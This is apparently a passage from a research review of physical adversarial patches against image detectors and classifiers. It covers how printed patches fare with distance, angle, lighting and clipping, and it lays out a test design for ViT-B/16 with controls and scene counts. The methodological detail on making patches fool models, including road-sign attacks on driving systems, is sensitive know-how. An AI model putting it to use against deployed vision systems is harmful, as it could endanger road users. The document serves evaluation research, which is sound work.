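The gain from the learned term agrees with Yuan and Zhang's finding that preparing for geometric changes makes a patch work from more views. But the high rates probably do not apply to patches like G-Patch, because these pictures keep some features of a real stop sign. In a digital test, the patches shrank from about 30% of the image to 5%, equivalent to moving about 2.4 times as far away. Success fell only from 91.73% to 87.34% with ordinary stop-sign pictures, but from 51.71% to 20.42% with pictures that lacked the octagonal shape.

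Ji and colleagues also printed a patch made by Brown and colleagues' method, and it never fooled any of the five detectors. This is limited evidence against such patches, because the researchers kept only the best-performing one. The zero success rate at the main site therefore apparently comes from one design in 15 photographs. The patch also filled only 1.5–2% of the picture, whereas Brown and colleagues' own printed patch had to be large to affect a model it had not been optimised for.

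In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh compared printed and digital patches at the same angles. They printed a patch for the detector YOLOv3 on ordinary paper and placed it in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch was meant to suppress all detections from anywhere in the scene. It still worked when they rotated it up to 40° about either of two axes, but stopped working beyond 20° about the third, which appears to be the camera's line of sight.

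Yuan and Zhang, by contrast, found that rotation about the line of sight mattered less than other camera movements. The two attacks were optimised for rotation in different ways, so tolerance to rotation may depend more on the optimisation than on the model. In the Graz test, the digital patch was stronger than the printed one, but angle and size affected both in much the same way. Digital tests therefore seem to predict the effects of geometry reasonably well, though they were much less reliable for the effects of light.

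### Brightness and coloured light

Schack and colleagues varied the room lighting from 4 to 61 lux. They fixed the camera's exposure, because automatic exposure would have compensated for much of the change. Dimming the light hardly affected how well the printed patch worked. In very bright light, however, the detector performed as well as it did with no patch in the scene. The digital patch worked equally well across the whole range.

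The cause was clipping, which happens when a camera receives more light than it can record. If two areas of the pattern have pixel values of 100 and 200 on a scale that ends at 255, doubling the light should raise them to 200 and 400. The second value stops at 255, so the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 55. At about 2.6 times the original light, both areas are recorded as white and the pattern disappears. A phone normally shortens its exposure to prevent this, but a patch in direct sun can still clip when the phone sets the exposure for a darker scene around it.

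The digital and physical results differed more in the tests of coloured light. When the researchers lit the scene with an adjustable lamp, the printed patch failed at hues between 200° and 300° on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. When they changed the hue of the image files instead, the patch weakened only slightly, at hues between 150° and 200°. The detector worked under every lamp colour when there was no patch, so the change came from the patch losing its effect. The researchers repeated the brightness and hue tests with a second camera to check that the results did not depend on the first.

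The paper's headline "64% discrepancy" compares the detector's average precision in the real scene, 0.40, with 0.14 in the closest digital imitation. Lower average precision means a stronger patch, so the attack looked much stronger in the digital test than it was in the real scene. The 64% is not a fall in the attack's success rate, and it describes one lamp colour rather than the typical difference between digital and physical tests.

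A digital colour change can be misleading because it may not reproduce the way coloured light shrinks the differences between colours. A blue lamp gives off little red or green light. If it cuts the red channel to a tenth and the green to a fifth, a red stripe of (200, 40, 40) becomes (20, 8, 40), and a green stripe of (40, 200, 40) becomes (4, 40, 40). The difference between them falls from 160 to 16 in the red channel and from 160 to 32 in the green. Shao's colour shifts left such differences intact. The Graz result is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Shao's test shows G-Patch would survive coloured light, even though YOLOv3 is a different model.

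These conditions were extreme, however, and ordinary daylight or white lamps vary much less in colour. The aerial simulation showed little difference between morning, midday and evening, whereas *REAP* found a large difference between results with and without realistic lighting. Together, these results suggest that moderate changes in light may matter little as long as the camera preserves the pattern's contrast.

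### Errors without an optimised pattern

In the cut-out test, YOLOv2's confidence in detecting a person fell with distance even when the screen was blank or showed random noise. Without a correction for this drop, such as attack gain, the raw success rate can stay level or rise with distance while the patch loses its effect.

Covering part of an object can also cause errors. In Bagley and colleagues' digital tests, a patch of random noise had little effect on YOLOv2 but cut the average precision of DETR, a transformer, from 100% to 77.68%. That fall was nearly half as large as the one their optimised patches caused. If ViT-B/16 is similarly sensitive, comparing an optimised patch only with a patch-free scene could overstate the pattern's effect, because any printed sheet could cause many of the same errors.

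The choice of control can also change the measured effect of a patch's pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared patches with plain and noisy squares in image files. Averaged over three detectors on COCO, mean average precision was 28.32% with the paper's patch, 50.48% with a white square, 54.24% with a grey square and 56.27% with random noise. The pattern therefore lowered mean average precision by about 22 points compared with the white square and 28 points compared with noise.

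Zhu and colleagues' physical evidence is much weaker. They printed the patches and photographed them on vehicles outdoors from various viewpoints, among people and vehicles, and on people indoors. They conclude that the attack "consistently achieves high attack success rates", but they publish only example photographs, without a success rate or a count of failures, so these have the same limits as Shao's eight photographs.

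### From detectors to ViT-B/16

Distance, angle and lighting change the image before it reaches any model, so they should generally weaken a patch against ViT-B/16 as well. How much weakening a patch can withstand before it fails depends on the model and on how the attacker made the patch.

Detectors often receive larger pictures than ViT-B/16 does, which gives a patch more pixels at the same distance. Zhu and colleagues used pictures of 416 × 416 pixels to optimise their patches, compared with 224 × 224 for ViT-B/16. If both models receive the whole photograph, a patch that is 80 pixels wide for the detector is only 43 pixels wide for ViT-B/16. The camera would have to be about 1.9 times closer for ViT-B/16 to receive the same 80 pixels. In digital tests, Ji and colleagues pasted patches 150 pixels wide into street pictures of 1,600 × 900 pixels. If software squeezed the whole picture to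 fit ViT-B/16, the patch would measure 21 × 37 pixels.

Detectors and classifiers also fail in different ways. Suppose a patch lowers the confidence for "cup" from 0.90 to 0.40. A detector that reports only objects above 0.50 misses the cup, and the attack succeeds. A classifier still outputs "cup" unless another label scores above 0.40. But a classifier trained on ImageNet has separate labels for "cup" and "coffee mug", so a small change may be enough to produce a wrong label. Bagley and colleagues describe person detectors as harder to fool than classifiers, but that cannot serve as a general rule for converting success rates between the two.

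Targeted attacks differ even more between detectors and classifiers. A detector can report both a real cup and a false stop sign, but ViT-B/16 gives one label to the whole picture, so the target label has to score higher than the labels of all the other objects in view. A small patch that makes a detector report a false stop sign in a street scene might never make "stop sign" the classifier's top label. If the patch fills much of the picture, its target label can score highest, as with the toaster patch beside the banana.

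The patch's position relative to the object may also matter less for ViT-B/16 than for YOLOv3. In the Graz scene, a digital patch no longer hid the tennis racket from YOLOv3 when the two were more than about 400 pixels apart. ViT-B/16's attention spans the whole image. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each position, and these patches worked about equally well in the corner and the centre. A patch at the far side of the frame might therefore still affect ViT-B/16 if it is large enough and is not cropped out.

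## Designing a physical test of a patch on ViT-B/16

Nobody appears to have published a success rate for a printed patch on a named version of ViT-B/16 across a range of distances, angles and light levels. The test can be done with ordinary equipment, namely a phone, a tripod, a printer and a light meter. Most of the effort goes into finding about 40 different scenes, because extra photographs of the same scene add little information. The test also needs control photographs, since the model can mislabel a picture for reasons unrelated to the patch's pattern.

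### Choices to make before the first photograph

Researchers should choose the model, the preparation of the photographs, the target label and the patch before they photograph any test scene. If they try several combinations and report only the best, they will overstate the success rate, because the best result is partly due to luck.

Testers need to keep the exact weights file and the code that resizes and crops the photographs, because versions of ViT-B/16 differ in how easily a patch fools them and the crop changes the patch's projected size.

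A universal patch such as G-Patch suits this test because the same print can go into every scene. Researchers should draw the target label at random from labels for objects that appear in none of the scenes. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper and colleagues made 250 universal patches with each of several methods and found that the patches' strength varied widely, largely because of the target labels. A single patch might have a label that is unusually easy to target, so researchers should repeat at least the head-on photographs with patches for several other labels.

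*Overview*, the guide to patches for the HEART image-model testing library, advises keeping the data for optimising a patch separate from the data for testing it. Researchers can likewise use a few pilot scenes to choose a patch and practise, but should leave those scenes out of the results.

Selecting the best patches can also distort a comparison between image files and prints. Casper and colleagues made 100 further patches, printed the ten with the highest average confidence in image files and photographed each beside nine objects. A ResNet50 gave the target label an average confidence of 0.312 in the photographs, which was a drop of less than half from the image files. Some of that drop may come from selection rather than printing, because the best ten of 100 would probably also score lower on new image files. Measuring the chosen patch again on new files would separate the two effects.

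### Control photographs

For every photograph of the patch, researchers should take three more from the same position in the same light: one without a patch, one with a random pattern of the same size in its place, and one with an ordinary picture of the target object there.

The photograph without a patch shows whether the model would have failed anyway. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built this check into their success rate for altered road signs:

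ASR = (views labelled correctly without the alteration and as the target with it) / (views labelled correctly without the alteration)

This formula excludes views that the model gets wrong without the alteration, so a report should also state how many views it excludes. Attack gain includes those views and subtracts the errors the model makes without the alteration.

The random pattern shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the scene or adding a colourful distraction. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, used a plain white square for a similar purpose. They fixed one of three patches, or the white square, to a clear plastic sheet in front of a green vase. The patches were meant to hide the vase from the YOLOv2 detector. The table shows how far each one lowered the detection rate, averaged over 20 combinations of distance,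 position and lamp.

| Object on the sheet | Average fall in detection rate |
|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 53.6 points |
| Patch 2 | 42.4 points |
| Patch 3 | 13.5 points |
| White square | 24.1 points |

Patch 3 did worse than blank paper, and the white square had almost half the effect of the best patch. Covering the vase was especially important in this test because the patch stayed in place while the vase moved back, so it blocked more and more of the vase from view. A centred white square hid the vase in all 500 video frames when the vase was 15 inches behind the sheet in halogen light.

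A copy of the patch, cut into small pieces and shuffled, would be a better control than a white square because it keeps the patch's colours. The pieces should be much smaller than the tiles in ViT-B/16's input, because pieces as large as a tile might still carry some of the attack.

The ordinary picture of the target tests whether a patch works simply because the model recognises the target object in it. Brown and colleagues compared a picture of a toaster with their patches in image files, using 400 images for each patch size, and the picture did much worse. Casper and colleagues also used image files and found that pictures of the target class received an average confidence of only 0.0024. Neither team photographed a printed picture of the target as a control.

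Researchers can also digitally paste the patch file into the photographs taken without a patch, so this comparison needs no new ones. If the pasted patch works and the printed one fails, the failure probably comes from printing, light or the camera. If both fail, the patch is too weak for that scene or size.

### A grid of distances, angles and light levels

Outdoor scenes are usually brighter than indoor ones, so a test can mistake the effect of the scene for the effect of light. Suppose a patch succeeds in 70% of indoor photographs and 40% of outdoor ones, whatever the light. If all the indoor photographs are dim and all the outdoor ones are bright, bright light will seem to have weakened the patch. A crossed grid prevents this by combining every distance with every angle and light level in every scene.

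Eykholt and colleagues tested road signs on an incomplete grid of distances and angles. They photographed signs from 15 positions, but used angles of 45° and 60° only at 5 feet, and took only head-on photographs from 25 feet onwards. Their results therefore cannot show whether an attack that works at a steep angle close up also works at that angle from farther away.

The table gives a workable grid for a patch printed 20 cm wide. The distances assume the Pixel 6a and the central crop described earlier.

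| Factor | Levels | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 43, about half of them outdoors | A different place and object each time |
| Projected size | 80, 48 and 24 pixels | Camera at 0.65, 1.1 and 2.2 m |
| Angle | 0°, 30° and 60° | Camera moves along an arc around the patch |
| Light on the patch | About 200 and 5,000 lux | Light meter held against the patch |

The sizes are for a head-on view and range from one at which the digital G-Patch almost always succeeded to one at which it would probably fail. The angle should be measured from a line perpendicular to the patch, so that 0° always means a head-on view.

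Lux measures the light that reaches a surface. A modestly lit room has about 200 lux, and a cloudy day outdoors can provide 5,000. To test both levels in both settings, researchers can use a photographic lamp indoors and return to the outdoor scenes near dusk. Direct sun is far brighter and hard to match indoors, so it belongs in a separate outdoor test. Researchers also need to record the light's colour, since dusk light and lamplight differ in colour.

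Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero compared a 390-lumen halogen bulb with a 450-lumen LED. Lumens measure the light a bulb gives off, not the amount that reaches the patch. The patches worked less well under the LED, but the test cannot show whether brightness or colour was responsible, because the bulbs differed in both type and output.

### Camera settings, video and records

A patch's brightness in the model's input image depends on the camera's exposure as well as the light level in lux. With a fixed exposure, Schack and colleagues' brightest pictures clipped even though the light was no more than 61 lux, which is dimmer than a normal office.

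Automatic settings are the right choice for the main test, because people normally take phone photographs that way. However, the phone sets the exposure and white balance (its correction for the colour of the light) partly from the picture itself, so a large, bright patch can change the appearance of the whole scene. The shuffled patch helps control for this, because it has the same colours and should cause a similar adjustment. To find out why a patch fails, researchers can then repeat some of the photographs with exposure, white balance and focus locked, as Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero did.

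Still photographs suit the grid because the camera can stay at an exact position. Video is better for a moving camera, since it includes motion blur and shows how long an attack lasts. Eykholt and colleagues mounted a phone on a car, drove towards a stop sign at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. One set of stickers had succeeded in still photographs from all 15 positions, but succeeded in only 84.8% of the video frames. Frames from the same drive are not independent, even when some are skipped, so each drive should count as one trial.

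The record for each photograph should include:

- the original file, with its exposure time, sensor sensitivity, white balance, lens and zoom;
- the distance, angle, lux reading and light colour;
- the positions of the patch's corners in the 224-pixel input, which give its projected width and height;
- the printer, print settings, paper and printed size;
- the model's top labels and their scores.

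Researchers should keep every failed attempt and decide in advance what makes a photograph unusable, such as a person walking in front of the patch. They should also shuffle the order of the patch and controls at each position, so that fading daylight does not always affect the same one. Shao's report on G-Patch omits most of this information.

### The number of scenes

For independent photographs, the number needed to estimate a success rate p to within a margin e is

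n = 1.96²·p·(1 − p)/e²

The factor 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. For a rate near 50% and a margin of error of 10 percentage points, n is about 96.

Photographs of the same scene are not independent, because the object, background and print stay the same. The design effect states how many times more photographs this requires:

D = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of photographs per scene under one condition, and ρ is the correlation between results within a scene. ρ is 0 when results from the same scene are no more alike than results from different scenes, and 1 when all photographs of a scene give the same result. With 25 photographs per scene and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 8.2, so the test needs about 790 photographs from 32 scenes for each condition.

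| Photographs per scene | Design effect | Scenes needed | Total photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | about 96 | about 96 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 43 | 215 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 32 | 800 |
| 500 | 150.7 | 29 | 14,500 |

The totals are slightly higher than the calculated minimum because the number of scenes must be a whole number. Going from 25 to 500 photographs per scene reduces the number of scenes required by only three, and the test needs at least 29 scenes however many photographs each one has. This is because extra photographs make the rate for each scene more precise but provide no information about other scenes.

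Five photographs of each setup in each scene is a reasonable compromise. The photographer can shift the framing slightly each time so that the tile grid falls on a different part of the patch. The test has 18 combinations of size, angle and light, each photographed with the patch and with three controls, which makes 360 photographs per scene and 15,480 in total. The 10-point margin applies to all 43 scenes together, and it would be about 14 points for the indoor or outdoor scenes alone.

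The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, and the pilot scenes should provide a better estimate. If ρ were 0.6, the test would need 66 scenes with five photographs each. For frames from a fixed camera, ρ can be close to 1. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero recorded 500 frames for each of 80 combinations of covering, distance, position and lamp. In 53 of the combinations, the number of vase detections was either 0 or 500.

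By the same formula, if ρ was 0.3, Yuan and Zhang's photographs of seven objects carried about as much information as 23 independent ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the 90 photographs in their own test were not independent.

### Results by condition and the APRICOT photographs

A report should give a separate result for each combination of size, angle and light. Each result needs the number of scenes and photographs, and the targeted and untargeted rates for the patch and all three controls. To calculate a 95% interval for each rate, researchers can draw 43 scenes at random from the 43, allowing repeats, recalculate the rate, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. Drawing whole scenes instead of single photographs preserves the correlation between photographs of the same scene.

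*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), the largest public set of photographed patches, shows that a single average can be seriously misleading. The team printed 60 patches intended to make CNN detectors report objects that were not there, and twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of them in public places. The table shows how often patches made for the detector Faster R-CNN made it report the target object, in digital files and in photographs.

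| Patch's share of the picture | Files tested | Success in files | Photographs | Success in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100 | 7% | 333 | 15% |
| 10–20% | 120 | 64% | 9 | 100% |
| Over 20% | 80 | 83% | 2 | 100% |
| All sizes | 300 | 50% | 344 | 17% |

The overall success rate fell from 50% in files to 17% in photographs because the patch was small in almost all the photographs. For every size of patch, the rate was higher in the photographs. This does not prove that printing helped, since two of the groups are tiny and the backgrounds differed. Untargeted success with small patches did fall, from 80% to 41%.

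Angles were just as uneven, with only 1.5% of the photographs showing a patch at more than 45°. For the Faster R-CNN patches, the untargeted rate at these angles was 78%, compared with 42% head-on, but the 78% comes from nine photographs. A planned grid would have provided enough photographs at every angle.

APRICOT is nevertheless a good model for sharing results. Braunegg and colleagues describe the printer, the matte card and the 10-inch patches. MITRE's *APRICOT* page has the photographs, with records of each patch's target, intended model, position and angle, and whether the card was bent, as it was in about a quarter of the pictures. This lets other researchers add to the set. For the 2021 defence study *Segment and Complete*, for example, three annotators traced the exact outline of every patch.

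A similar dataset for ViT-B/16 would need several changes. APRICOT has no lux readings, and three people judged the angles afterwards from the pictures; all three agreed on only about 70% of them. Each volunteer received three patches, which suggests that only one person photographed each patch. Differences in results between patches could therefore be due to how each person took the photos.

APRICOT also lacks matching photographs without a patch. Braunegg and colleagues partly made up for this by counting only detections that overlapped the patch. ViT-B/16 gives one label to the whole picture, so a test on it can't use this method and needs the matching photographs. The APRICOT pictures could still show whether patches made for CNN detectors transfer to ViT-B/16, but not how well a patch made for ViT-B/16 works.

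### When a simulation is enough

Photographing 43 scenes is slow, and for some questions it is unnecessary.

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of prints | High for every picture | Limited, especially outdoors | Highest | Measuring success in real conditions |
| Overlays | Very low | Complete | Depends on how well light and shape match the scene | Rejecting weak patches before printing |
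| Driving simulators | High to build, low to run | Complete, including weather | Artificial scenes | Dangerous situations and comparisons of conditions |
| Reconstructed scenes | Moderate for each scene | Camera position, but usually not light | Real surroundings, simulated patch | Mapping distance and angle |

An overlay can rule out a patch that is too weak to be worth printing, provided the software fits it correctly to the surface, but it can't confirm that a patch will work, since careless overlays greatly overestimated success from the side. Simulators are useful for isolating one factor, such as rain, though *REAP* notes that they are labour-intensive and less realistic. A laboratory screen like the one Bagley and colleagues used is enough for comparing patch designs.

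In a study of distance and angle, researchers can replace most of the photographs with renderings of a reconstructed scene, if they first compare the renderings with photographs of the same print. Yuan and Zhang's renderings matched the photographs reasonably well up to 3 m but not beyond. Ordinary reconstructions keep the lighting of the original scene, so researchers still have to photograph a printed patch in a dim room or on a bright street to find out whether it fools ViT-B/16 there.
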